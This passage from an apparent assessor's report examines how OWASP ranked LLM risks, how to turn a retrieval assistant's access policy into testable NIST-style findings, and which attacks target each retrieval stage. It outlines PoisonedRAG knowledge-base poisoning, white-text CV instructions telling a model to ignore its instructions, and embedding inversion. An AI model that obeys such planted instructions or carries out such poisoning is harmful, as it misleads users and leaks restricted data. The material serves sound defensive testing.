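The lower score ranks higher, so B overtakes A when 4 − 2*w* is less than 1 + 11*w*, or once *w* exceeds 3/13 (about 23%). With the same votes and incidents, A leads by 3.2 to 3.6 at a weight of 20%, but B leads by 3.5 to 3.75 at 25%.

OWASP probably did not average ranks with a weight of 75% on the vote and 25% on the incident data. Prompt injection came first in both the vote and the final list, but on incidents alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. Its average would therefore be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, Sensitive Information Disclosure is the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If it came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place from prompt injection. It would have done so even if it came seventh in the data,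 with an average of 3.25.

One possible explanation is that OWASP combined scores rather than ranks, which don't show the size of a lead. If prompt injection had 100 points from voters and 5 from the incident data, and Sensitive Information Disclosure had 60 from each, the weighted totals would be 76.25 and 60, and prompt injection would rank higher. The project leads may also have allowed for the low incident count. Invicti says their explanation for that count is the main reason the entry kept its place, whereas ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank. Neither account gives a formula, so anyone who wants to reproduce the ranking, or rely on a one-place difference between risks, would need to check OWASP's document.

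### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the scarcity of prompt injection in the data to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). If so, the public count understates the risk.

This could well be true, but a low count fits several other stories equally well. The number of recorded incidents is a product of four quantities:

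recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that become public × share filed under prompt injection

Suppose a database holds 50 such incidents (all the figures here are invented). Three different histories could each produce that count. In the first, which illustrates the defense effect, attackers made 100,000 attempts, good defenses let 1% through, and 5% of the successes became public. In the second, attackers made only 2,000 attempts, half succeeded, and 5% of the successes became public. In the third, attackers made 20,000 attempts, half succeeded, and 5% of the successes became public, but the classifiers filed nine out of ten of the resulting 500 records under some other risk.

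The misfiling of incidents deserves more attention than it has had. If an attacker hides instructions in an email that make an assistant leak a customer list, the incident involves prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and possibly excessive agency. A classifier that assigns one label per incident can record only one of the three. According to Eric, a diagram in OWASP's document separates the ways into a system from the weaknesses that amplify an attack and from its final impact, so the ten entries are not mutually exclusive. Victims are also likely to report what they lost, and may never learn how the attacker got in.

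Other statements from within OWASP fit poorly with the idea that defences are keeping the numbers down. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called injection an "unresolved problem" two months before the list came out. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The project leads could reasonably reply that the defences that work are the ones around the model. If an assistant cannot send mail, a hostile email may fool it completely without doing any harm worth reporting. But that reply changes the claim, because injection would then succeed often and only its consequences would be rare.

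The second entry on the list, leaks of sensitive data, also raises doubts about OWASP's explanation. Companies spend heavily on preventing these leaks, so a defense effect should lower that count too, yet there the vote and the data agree. Leaks may be harder to stop, or they may reach the public record more often because many laws require companies to report them. If leaks are reported more often, differences in reporting would explain the gap at least as well as differences in defense.

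The explanation also invites Herley's objection to security claims that no observation could refute. If many incidents show that a risk is serious, and few incidents show that people are working hard to contain it, no count could ever move the risk down the list. OWASP could avoid the objection by stating in advance what it would expect to see if the explanation were wrong. Researchers could collect the following data to tell the possibilities apart:

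| Explanation for the low count | What one would expect to see | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Weakly defended systems suffer far more successful attacks than well-defended ones that face the same attackers | Logs of attempts and successes, with a record of each system's defences |
| Few attackers try | Even undefended systems receive few hostile prompts | Traffic to decoy assistants left open on purpose |
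| Victims do not notice or do not publish | Insurers and incident-response firms hold many cases that are missing from public databases | Confidential counts set beside public ones |
| Classifiers file the incidents elsewhere | Injection becomes much more common when reviewers can give an incident several labels | A second reading of a sample, with separate fields for the way in and the harm |

The second reading would take the least work of these, because OWASP already has the records. Having two people independently read a few hundred of them would probably be enough to show whether misfiling is a large part of the explanation.

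An assessor has to test how the system under review responds to a hostile email whether or not OWASP is right. If OWASP is right, the low count describes organisations that have paid for defences, and is no evidence that an organisation without them is safe. If OWASP is wrong, the count still does not show how this particular system would respond. The dispute matters more when an organisation is dividing a budget between risks, because money spent on a threat that few attackers use can't be spent on the others.

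### Misinformation and the reverse gap

Voters ranked misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that a person or another program relies on, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incident count. This was the widest disagreement on the list, and misinformation ended up seventh. The project leads argue that a wrong answer now does more damage than it used to, because models' outputs trigger tool calls, become code and authorise actions.

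Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* plausibly attributes the gap to security practitioners thinking mainly about attackers, when many of these failures involve none. In those cases, a model gets something wrong and a downstream person or system relies on it. The article also says such failures are the most expensive, but a count of incidents does not measure their cost. The mix of sources may also contribute to the gap. Cases in which a chatbot misled someone fit more naturally in a database of AI harms than in a vulnerability database, so the position of misinformation must depend partly on how many records came from each. Splitting the count by database would show how much.

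OWASP's list includes accidental errors, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 mostly covers deliberate attacks, if ISO27001security's reading is right. An assessor who works only from the ISO standard could therefore overlook a kind of failure that is common in OWASP's data, while one who works from OWASP's list may spend time on errors that the client considers a matter for its quality team. It is best to agree with the client before the work begins on whether accidental errors are in scope.

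### Examples without counts

OWASP compiled its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, differently. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe a project whose first publication, in February 2025, was a taxonomy of threats to agents. Hundreds of people then contributed to the list, and an early public draft received thousands of comments. The project also appointed a review board of named experts, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, members of Microsoft's AI red team and Michael Bargury of Zenity. The board brings knowledge that an open vote might lack. However, Vassilev is also the first author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so the agreement between that taxonomy and OWASP's list does not come from two wholly independent sources.

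The announcement presents the list as a response to incidents and says that its risks are not theoretical. It names an example for six of the ten entries, including EchoLeak for the hijacking of an agent's goals and an incident at Replit for rogue agents. It names none for identity and privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust in agents. It also uses the word "incident" loosely, since EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported before anyone was known to have exploited it. Such an example shows that an attack is possible, which is enough to justify an entry on the list, but six examples cannot show which of the ten risks is the most common. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give no weights for votes or counts of incidents, so readers have less to check than for the 2026 list for language models.

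The case studies in MITRE ATLAS are more useful for a tester, because each one follows an attack step by step and names the technique used at each step. ATLAS labels whether each case was an attack by a real adversary or an exercise or demonstration by researchers. A case can be included only if someone finds it, considers it instructive and has enough detail to reconstruct it, so well-documented and novel attacks are likely to be over-represented, and quiet or repetitive ones may never appear. The share of case studies that use a technique is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of attackers who use it. An assessor can still replay the steps of a relevant case against the system under review and record where they fail.

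## How an assessor turns a requirement into a finding

NIST SP 800-53A explains how to assess the controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST (2022) issued the current revision in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. The procedure is for information systems in general but also works for AI systems. The assessor sets the scope, chooses and tailors the controls, breaks each one into statements small enough to check, gathers evidence, compares it with the statements and records the findings. The assessment should establish whether each control is in place, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. When announcing the draft, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST wrote that control assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

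In an invented example, a company has a retrieval system, called the document assistant, that answers staff questions from the 40,000 files in its document store. Everyone may open most of the files, but 5,000 are restricted to groups such as human resources or the board. The company's access policy contains the sentence "The assistant returns only files that the user may read."

### Setting the scope and tailoring the control

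The assessor first writes down what is under review: version 2.3 of the assistant, the index it searches, its cache of recent answers, and the job that copies file permissions from the document store into the index. The review does not cover whether those permissions are sensible, so if someone has shared the salary list with all staff by mistake, the assistant can show it to all staff and still meet the requirement. The report should mention this exclusion next to the finding, because a manager who reads "access control: satisfied" will probably assume the salary list is safe.

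The closest control in SP 800-53 is AC-3, Access Enforcement. In revision 4, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-3*, the system "enforces approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources" in accordance with the applicable policies. The discussion in revision 5, reproduced by STIG Viewer, includes processes that act on behalf of users and allows for enforcement inside an application. AC-3 therefore fits an assistant that searches on someone's behalf. But AC-3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own policy. If a company's policy let all staff read everything, an assistant that checked no permissions could satisfy AC-3, so the assessor needs the policy as well as the control.

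NIST describes its assessment procedures as a starting point that organisations can tailor. *Time to Assess?*, a ComplexDiscovery article relaying NIST's announcement, says an organisation uses its risk assessments to decide how extensive, rigorous and intensive the work should be. NIST's planned overlays for AI would make some of these choices in advance. In the example, the company decides that when someone loses access to a file, the assistant may take up to 15 minutes to reflect the change. The assessor needs this limit to judge whether a ten-minute delay is a failure, and records it with the name of the manager who approved it.

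### Control objectives, questions and testable requirements

The assessor could also start from a document written for AI. CSA's AI Controls Matrix v1.1 groups its control objectives into domains such as Identity and Access Management (IAM) and Application and Interface Security (AIS). Each objective has an identifier, a title and a specification that is often a single sentence. Bregkou explains that the spreadsheet also classifies every objective by type, owner, relevance, life-cycle stage and threat. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model can use the ownership column to find the objectives that an application provider is responsible for.

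CSA publishes separate audit steps for each role. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the best match for the document assistant is IAM-15, Authorization Mechanisms. It asks for processes and technical measures "to verify access to data and system functions is authorized". There are five audit steps. The auditor checks that:

- the company has documented its authorisation policies
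- roles or attributes restrict access, and some mechanism enforces the restriction
- the systems log denied attempts, and someone reviews the logs
- changes to the rules go through an approval process
- someone reviews the assignments periodically

An auditor could complete all five steps from policies, settings and logs without asking the assistant for a forbidden file. The guidelines call for testing elsewhere, but often the auditor only reads the results. For AIS-13, on running AI tools in isolated environments, the auditor reviews penetration test reports and the results of other security tests. This is still document review, and the finding can be no more reliable than the tests it draws on.

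The matching questionnaire is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It sets out the control specifications with self-assessment questions such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", classifies life-cycle stages and assets, and has a section where the company justifies its answers and provides evidence. It has 320 questions for 247 objectives, or about 1.3 each, so one "yes" can cover a whole objective. That "yes" is only the company's claim about itself. The justification is more useful to an assessor, provided it names something to check, as "Yes, see section 4 of the search design" does and "Yes, we restrict access appropriately" does not.

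OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* goes further towards testable wording. *序文* ("Preface"), a pre-release copy of its preface on a Japanese translation site, says that every requirement begins with "Verify that" and must be objectively checkable through testing, inspection or audit. The drafters excluded subjective or aspirational guidance. For each requirement in the final version, OWASP's research wiki lists the attacks the requirement defends against, concrete audit steps and known gaps. The chapters on access control and on memory, embeddings and vector databases are the most relevant to the document assistant.

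A testable requirement can still be easy to meet. The requirement that agent credentials "rotate on a defined schedule" leaves the interval to the company, so credentials that change every ten years could meet it. AISVS also leaves general application security, including login sessions, to OWASP's older standard for applications. An assessor who used only AISVS could therefore confirm that the assistant applies the right permissions to each account but miss a flaw that lets one employee log in as another.

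Control CN22 from FINOS, a foundation for open-source work in finance, matches the example more closely. It calls for applying the source data's access controls during retrieval, so that neither retrieval nor generation can expose content to unauthorised people. The assessor still has to work out what to check.

### Breaking the requirement into objectives

The requirement "The assistant returns only files that the user may read" is ambiguous. An assistant could fetch a passage from a restricted file, put it in the prompt and then write an answer that doesn't mention it. If "returns" refers only to what the user sees, the assistant has complied. ISC2 (2026), a professional body for security specialists, takes the stricter view that a system should never retrieve a passage the user may not see, rather than filter it out later. That seems right here, because the model might reveal a restricted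 passage once it is in the prompt. The choice also affects what evidence is needed, because the assessor can check what users see from an ordinary account but needs the search logs to check what the system retrieved.

SP 800-53A handles such problems by dividing a control into determination statements. The assessor judges each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, a compliance vendor's summary, explains. HITRUST, which runs its own certifiable security framework, does something similar in a draft requirement on generative AI. It numbers four parts separately: the data a model can reach, the model's capabilities, the management of its access, and authentication. For the document assistant, the assessor writes four objectives:

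1. Every passage in the index carries the permissions of the file it came from.
2. Every search applies the user's permissions before any passage enters the prompt.
3. When someone loses access to a file, the assistant stops using it for that person within 15 minutes.
4. The assistant reuses a cached answer only for people who may open every file behind it.

Objective 1 is needed because, as FINOS warns, the source's access boundaries can disappear when a company copies its files into a vector database. Objective 4 covers cached answers, which the policy's author may not have considered. If a director asks about a planned merger and the assistant stores the answer, a junior colleague who later asks the same question could receive it without a search. CSA's audit steps for AIS-14, on caches, include verifying that the application keeps users' cached content separate.

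Koch and Wellbrock offer a useful test of whether software can enforce a rule. A rule is a candidate for enforcement while the system runs if it is clear enough to automate and the software can both observe the event before or as it happens and intervene in time. A rule that fails any of these conditions is better suited to a later audit, provided someone can reconstruct what happened from the records.

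Objective 2 passes all four, because the search software can identify the user and look up the permissions before it returns anything. If the policy instead allowed staff to see only the files they need for their current task, the rule would no longer be clear enough to automate, since software cannot reliably determine what someone needs. The assessor would have to ask managers to judge a sample of cases, and two careful managers might disagree.

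### Examine, interview and test

*800-53a*, an online copy of NIST's SP 800-53A, lists four kinds of things an assessor can look into: specifications (documents such as policies and designs), mechanisms (safeguards in hardware, software or firmware), activities (such as making backups or monitoring a network) and individuals. The assessor can use three methods. Examining means reviewing or inspecting things such as documents, settings and records. Interviewing means questioning the people responsible. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

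The table shows what each method might turn up about the document assistant, and what the assessor could conclude from that method alone.

| Method | Evidence | Finding from this method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | The design document requires a permission check on every search, and the live configuration has it switched on. All 210,000 passages in the index carry the permissions that their files had when the copying job last ran. | Satisfied for objectives 1 and 2: the company has specified the check, switched it on and copied the permissions correctly. |
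| Interview | The lead engineer describes the check correctly, but mentions that the copying job runs once an hour and that a "related files" panel, added in September, has its own search. | Satisfied for objective 2 on the main search, by the engineer's account. Other than satisfied for objective 3, because an hourly job cannot reliably meet a 15-minute limit. |
| Test | An account without access asks 200 questions about 50 restricted files. The main search retrieves none of their passages, but the panel shows extracts from 7 of the files. After the assessor withdraws someone's access to a file, the assistant goes on using it for 52 minutes. | Other than satisfied for objectives 2 and 3. The main search worked for these questions. |

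An assessor who examined only documents and settings would have reported the permission check as satisfied. Every observation behind that finding would have been accurate, but the design document was older than the panel. After an examination, "satisfied" means that the company has specified and configured a safeguard. After an interview, it means that someone responsible understands the safeguard and reports that it is in use. After a test, it means that the safeguard worked on the occasions when the assessor tried it. If a report uses the same word for all three, readers can't tell which of these the assessor established.

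An assessor can check objective 1 better by examination than by testing, since one database query compares the permissions of all 210,000 passages, while questions to the assistant would reach only a few. Interviews are weak proof that something works but are very good for finding out where to look. If the engineer had not mentioned the panel, the assessor might have tested only the main search and missed all seven leaks. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2* summarises NIST's rule as choosing the method that suits the objective rather than the one most convenient for the assessor. Reading documents is usually the most convenient method because it needs no test accounts and cannot disrupt a live system.

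Some gaps are so short that only a timed test would measure them. AWS has published a retrieval design that stores each document's permissions in a separate file, and it acknowledges a brief window between when a document is uploaded and when that file is created. The design reduces the risk by keeping documents out of the index until their permissions exist, but AWS warns companies that index continuously or at short intervals to check the timing. The queue that feeds the tagging step has a default batching window of 30 seconds. A company could copy the design, shorten the indexing interval and still have paperwork that looked correct. To check, an assessor could upload a restricted file and ask about it every few seconds from an account without access.

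The cache needs a separate test because the 200 questions could not reveal a leak there, since nobody with access had asked them first. The assessor therefore asks 30 questions from a director's account and immediately repeats each one from an ordinary account. None of the stored answers reaches the ordinary account, so objective 4 is satisfied for those 30 pairs.

### Recording the finding and its limits

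The assessor now writes up objective 2:

> The finding is "other than satisfied." The policy requires the assistant to use only files that the user may read. On 12 November 2026, the assessor asked four questions about each of 50 randomly chosen restricted files, using an account without access to them. According to the search logs, the main search in version 2.3 retrieved no restricted passages, but the "related files" panel showed extracts from 7 of the 50 files. The test used ordinary questions and did not include hostile prompts or files with hidden instructions.

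With this record, another assessor could repeat the test. The company can also see from the finding what to repair, which it could not from a bare "fail". The last sentence distinguishes this test from an attack test, where someone would deliberately try to defeat the permission check.

The main search leaked none of the 50 restricted files tested, but some of the others could still leak. If 6% of restricted files leaked, a random sample of 50 would include no leaking files about 4.5% of the time (0.94^50). The assessor can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% leak under questions like these. With 5,000 restricted files, almost 300 could still leak. Asking four questions about each file doesn't make the sample 200 independent trials, because a file with wrong permissions will probably leak on all four. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% leak, the assessor would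 need to test about 300 files and find no leaks.

Assessors sometimes lack the evidence to decide. If the company had refused access to the search logs, the assessor could not have established whether restricted passages entered the prompt. Under SP 800-53A, an assessor in that position can record "other than satisfied" and give the missing evidence as the reason. Recording "satisfied" would reward the company for withholding the logs, though the finding may seem harsh if its assistant works perfectly.

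Two of the four objectives are satisfied and two are not. The policy contains the word "only", so a single open route breaks it, and calling the result 50% compliance would be misleading. The same reasoning applies to research prototypes with impressive figures. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that their software for controlling agents intervened in 94.8% of events that violated policy. That is a useful safeguard, but an assessor judging it against a rule with no exceptions would record "other than satisfied" for the remaining 5.2%.

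### What crosswalks can and cannot transfer

Companies rarely have to satisfy just one document. An assessor who has tested the document assistant against AC-3 may also want to use the result for CSA's matrix and AISVS. A crosswalk saves a lot of searching, but each row records somebody's judgement that two texts are similar, so the assessor still has to read both.

Coverage in a crosswalk also depends on the direction of the mapping. Bregkou reports that 85% of the objectives in CSA's matrix have a full counterpart in AIC4, the German cybersecurity agency's catalogue for AI cloud services. That figure does not show what share of AIC4 the CSA matrix covers. If catalogue A has 100 controls, including all 10 in catalogue B, then A covers all of B, but B covers only a tenth of A.

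The summary ratings need a similar check. Bregkou rates both AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 as "High" alignment, although AIUC-1 fully matches only 28% of CSA's objectives and the ISO standard matches 59%. The EU AI Act gets only "Moderate", even though it has no counterpart for 34% of the objectives, compared with 42% for AIUC-1. Bregkou's reason is that 97 of the 104 objectives missing from AIUC-1 concern matters such as physical security, which the scheme deliberately leaves to other standards. Without those 97, AIUC-1 fully matches 70 of 150 objectives (47%) and lacks only 7, which makes the rating defensible. But a company that has AIUC-1 without the companion standards still has to address all 104 missing objectives.

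A requirement's title is a poor guide to what it covers. CSA's IAM-05 and HITRUST's draft requirement both concern least privilege, the principle of granting no more access than a task needs. Under CSA's audit steps for IAM-05, the assessor checks that privileges match people's job responsibilities, whereas HITRUST's requirement restricts the data and capabilities of the AI model. A company could give every employee only the access their job requires and still run the document assistant under an account that can read all 40,000 files, in which case evidence for IAM-05 would not count as evidence for the HITRUST requirement.

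The Art of Service's commercial crosswalk links NIST's section on examining, interviewing and testing to a CSA control called Audit and Assurance Policy and Procedures. This match is stranger, because having an audit policy is quite different from choosing a suitable method for each objective, though the vendor fairly presents evidence for the linked control as only a starting point. An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and miss a match because the titles differ. The Infrastructure & Virtualization Security domain in CSA's cloud catalogue is called Infrastructure Security in the AI matrix, but Bregkou notes that the scope and controls are otherwise identical.

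Changes between versions cause errors that are harder to spot, because an old reference can still look valid. In FINOS's *Controls*, the vector database control CCC.Vector.CN03 applies access policies to documents and fields on every kind of query. In FINOS's *Enforce Metadata-Level Access Controls*, a development version, the same identifier covers only the metadata fields used to filter searches. For the document assistant, the first control protects a restricted file's contents, while the second protects only labels such as its author or department. A crosswalk that cites the identifier without a version could refer to either control.

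AISVS changed in a similar way. The pre-release preface describes 14 chapters, but version 1.0 has 12, so a reference to chapter 13 no longer matches any chapter. Tripathi and colleagues may have worked from a draft, since they list privacy and human oversight among the AISVS categories and neither is a chapter title in version 1.0. CSA's changes were smaller, from 243 objectives in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) to 247 now, but secondary accounts of them can still mislead. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists the Model Security domain among the additions in version 1.1, while Bregkou traces it to version 1.0.

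Crosswalks also make it easy to count one observation several times. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AC-3*, a company that holds ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, already has evidence for 163 of 300 controls in SP 800-53. Reusing evidence is sensible if it concerns the right system, because it avoids repeating tests. But records about the company's office network are not evidence about the document assistant's index, even if the crosswalk matches the controls involved.

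If an assessor enters one successful permission test under AC-3, IAM-15, AISVS and the HITRUST requirement, the summary shows four green rows, which a reader may take for four independent confirmations. If the test had the same likelihood ratio as the earlier attack test (4.75), a reader who counted all four rows would raise an estimate from 50% to 99.8%, when the single pass supports only 83%. The assessor can make the repetition visible by numbering each piece of evidence and printing that number in every row that relies on it.

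### Why a Top 10 gives no pass mark

An assessor can use a risk list to decide what to look for and to label what turns up. On OWASP's list for language models, the document assistant's leaks belong under Sensitive Information Disclosure and perhaps also under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. But a statement that the assistant "passes the OWASP Top 10" has no clear meaning, because the list does not set the number of attempts, the kind of attacker or the acceptable rate of failure. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz similarly criticize the 2025 edition for identifying vulnerabilities without offering a method for an assessment from start to finish.

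Their chatbot trial shows how much the finding depends on the missing limit. The 15% success rate after the repairs was an average across five categories of attack: 10% for direct jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, 15% for manipulation of the context, and 20% for role-play and for instructions split across an email. The chatbot would have passed if the owner had set an overall limit of 15%, but would have failed in two categories if that limit had applied to each one. It would also have failed if the owner had tolerated no successful attacks through retrieved documents. All three limits are compatible with the OWASP list.

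The document assistant's policy avoids this difficulty because the word "only" sets the limit at zero. Zero is a reasonable limit for a permission check, which ordinary software can enforce exactly. It is much harder to achieve for prompt injection, so the owner has to choose a tolerable rate and restrict what a successful attack can reach. The owner should choose the rate before the test, because someone who has already seen a result of 15% will be tempted to decide that 15% is acceptable.

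## What the documents cover for retrieval systems

An attacker can interfere with a retrieval system at any stage: the source documents, ingestion, the vector store, the search, the prompt or the model's answer. Few of the security documents follow this order. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) criticises OWASP's 2025 list for not modelling the stages and for treating retrieval risks as subcases of broader ones. This criticism is a little harsh, since the list has an entry on vectors and embeddings (eighth in 2025, ninth in 2026), but the entry does mix problems from several stages.

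A document can name a risk, suggest or call for a control, or set a testable requirement. For example, an assessor worried about access to restricted files could read that leaks between customers are possible, or that the database should take permissions into account. A more specific requirement from FINOS is that when a query filters on a metadata field, the service "MUST verify the requester is authorized to access that field". FINOS applies this requirement only to amber and red data, the two more sensitive of its classes.

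There is less evidence on defences than on attacks. Of the 43 publications that Nouyep and colleagues analysed, 31 focus on attacks and only 9 on defences. Their catalogue still lists 72 mitigations, so many of these have probably had little testing.

### Source documents

Anyone who can edit a source can try to plant false information in it. In the best-known experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues picked questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and wrote texts to make the system give that answer. Each text had two parts. The first made the search find the text, and in the simplest version it was the question itself. The second, written by a language model, supported the wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a database of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

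OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* names data poisoning as one of five risks. Its suggested mitigations, which seem to fit this attack, include accepting data only from trusted and verified sources and regularly auditing the knowledge base. It gives no number or method for either measure, although the method matters a great deal.

One of the databases in the experiment held about 2.7 million texts. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have roughly a 0.2% chance of seeing any of the five planted for a given question. A 95% chance would require reading about 45% of the database, or 1.2 million texts, and the auditor would still have to notice that the planted text was false. A better audit would start from important questions and inspect the passages that the search returns for them, since planted texts must appear there for the attack to work. This would take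 a few hours, but it would only cover questions that the auditor thinks of.

Restricting who can write to the sources should help more, but how much depends on the system. A company can do this for a policy manual with three editors but not for customers' emails, which are useful to an assistant because outsiders write them.

The experimental results are also more mixed than the 90% figure suggests. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Baolei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences. The attacks worked well on standard sets of questions and documents but much less well on expanded versions of them, perhaps because a question with many genuine sources leaves less room for planted ones. However, the defences did not give robust protection, and more elaborate retrieval systems, including agents, remained vulnerable. An assessor should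 therefore try the attack on the client's own documents, especially on topics that only one or two of them cover.

The other documents are less specific to this stage. NIST's AI 100-2e2025 describes attacks through a poisoned knowledge base. AI 600-1 suggests verifying that retrieval data are grounded, meaning tied to reliable sources, but doesn't specify how an assessor would check. CSA's AI Controls Matrix has a control on data poisoning. OWASP's verification standard, AISVS, opens with a chapter on the integrity and traceability of training data. A retrieval system's documents are not training data, so an assessor has to look in later chapters for requirements that fit.

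### Ingestion

Nouyep and colleagues split ingestion into acquiring, preprocessing and indexing documents, because only acquisition takes in material directly from outsiders. Preprocessing and indexing have no direct attack surface, but a malicious document can still reach them after it is acquired. Of the 38 attacks in their catalogue, 12 start with ingested documents.

OWASP's main example is a job application in which a candidate adds white text on a white background to a CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. A recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the software extracts the hidden text along with the rest. OWASP recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. Detection is essential because the attack relies on software that discards the white colour and keeps the words, and a tool that only ignored formatting would do the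 same.

An assessor can test this advice by preparing, say, 20 files with hidden sentences (white text, tiny type, comments, text outside the page) and counting how many reach the index. Cleaning that removes every hidden sentence would still let visible instructions through. A chatbot trial by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz provides some evidence that cleaning helps. They stripped markup and tagged customers' emails at the same time, so the trial does not show how much each repair contributed.

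The Cloud Security Alliance's control on input validation, AIS-09, requires the organisation to "validate, filter, modify or block" hostile input as necessary. Its audit steps include checking that red-team exercises take place, and they mention attacks in several languages and in media other than text, but not retrieved documents. An auditor who takes "input" to mean what users type could complete every step without uploading a file.

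Numerical checks can be even less relevant to the threat. One control in FINOS's catalogue for vector databases calls for structural and numerical validation of embeddings before indexing, to prevent poisoning or corruption. Such a check can catch a vector with the wrong number of entries or one altered by hand. It can't catch the texts in *PoisonedRAG*, at least in the simple version, because the system's own embedding model turns them into normal vectors, as it does with any other text. The control is worth having against corruption, but an assessor should not accept it as evidence of resistance to poisoned documents.

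The same catalogue allows only privileged identities to create, delete, replace or redirect an index. The value of this restriction is clear without an experiment, because someone who can redirect the application to another index can replace all its documents at once without getting any text past the filters. For the same reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the indexing pipeline and the stores of proprietary documents among the components on which the whole system's security depends.

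They also note that poisoning at this stage persists in the index and may not take effect until later. If a company deletes a hostile page from its wiki on Monday but rebuilds the index on Sundays, the assistant can keep using the page for six days. A tester can measure the delay by deleting a harmless marked document and asking about it until it disappears from the answers.

### Embeddings and the vector store

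Researchers have shown since at least 2020 that vectors can reveal the text they were made from. A company might still protect its vectors less carefully than its files because they look like meaningless numbers, and this would put the text at risk. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in the original sentences from popular kinds of embedding.

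Morris and colleagues (2023) went further in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their method guesses the hidden text and embeds the guess. A trained model then compares the resulting vector with the stolen one and corrects the guess, and the process repeats until the two vectors nearly match. The method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are only about 25 English words long, and it also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. Exact recovery was much rarer for the longer passages that retrieval systems commonly store, but an attacker looking for a name or a diagnosis does not need every word.

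The attacker in that experiment could send text to the same embedding model that the victim used. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did not need this access. They translated vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one without any matching pairs of text and vector. The translations reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true vectors (1 would be identical in direction). This was close enough to infer sensitive facts about the documents, so keeping the name of the embedding model secret is a weak defence.

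Embedding inversion is probably the clearest case of a well-measured attack with vague guidance. OWASP names it as a risk and cites Song and Raghunathan's paper, but none of the four mitigations in the 2025 entry is specific to it. The closest is access control, which helps because an attacker cannot invert vectors they never obtain. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* extends the warning to prompt logs and caches and recommends access management, encryption and auditing. Encryption protects vectors on a stolen disk or backup, but most databases have to decrypt them to search them, so it does little against someone who has taken over the running service.

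Morris and colleagues tested a more specific defence, adding a small amount of random noise to each vector. This greatly reduced what their method recovered, with little loss in search quality. An attacker who trained a new model on noisy vectors might do better, so a company should not rely on noise alone. But the experiment suggests how a requirement could be made testable. The company could run a current inversion attack on 500 of its own vectors and set a limit on how many names the attack may recover.

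NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for embedding inversion. The nearest class, data reconstruction, concerns a model's training data. AI 600-1 has no action specific to vector stores, but CSA's control on caches, AIS-14, covers stored embeddings. AISVS has the most coverage, with a chapter of testable requirements on memory, embeddings and vector databases. An assessor should read the gaps noted in its companion wiki before treating a pass as strong evidence.

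Published accounts disagree on whether OWASP's own entry changed in 2026. Invicti describes its scope as unchanged. HackerDNA, which sells security training, says in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that the entry now covers agents' memory, caches that match questions by meaning, and software that removes duplicates. An SC Media article produced with OWASP also mentions memory and semantic search. The 2025 text is about retrieval-augmented generation throughout, so the scope seems to have widened. A company that tested only its document search against the 2025 entry may now have more to test.

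### Search and access rights

The documents agree most about this stage, and their wording here comes closest to being checkable. OWASP recommends permission-aware vector stores, with strict partitions between groups of users. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare a missing permission check to a familiar flaw in web applications, in which a user changes the number in a web address and sees someone else's record. CSA's matrix has a general control on authorisation, and AISVS has chapters on access control and vector databases. NIST's two AI documents add little here, presumably because this is an ordinary access control problem, which SP 800-53 covers.

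Recent product flaws support the emphasis. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 entry cites a flaw in Milvus, a vector database, and another in RAGFlow, a retrieval platform, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Both were conventional authentication or authorisation failures, unrelated to the geometry of vectors.

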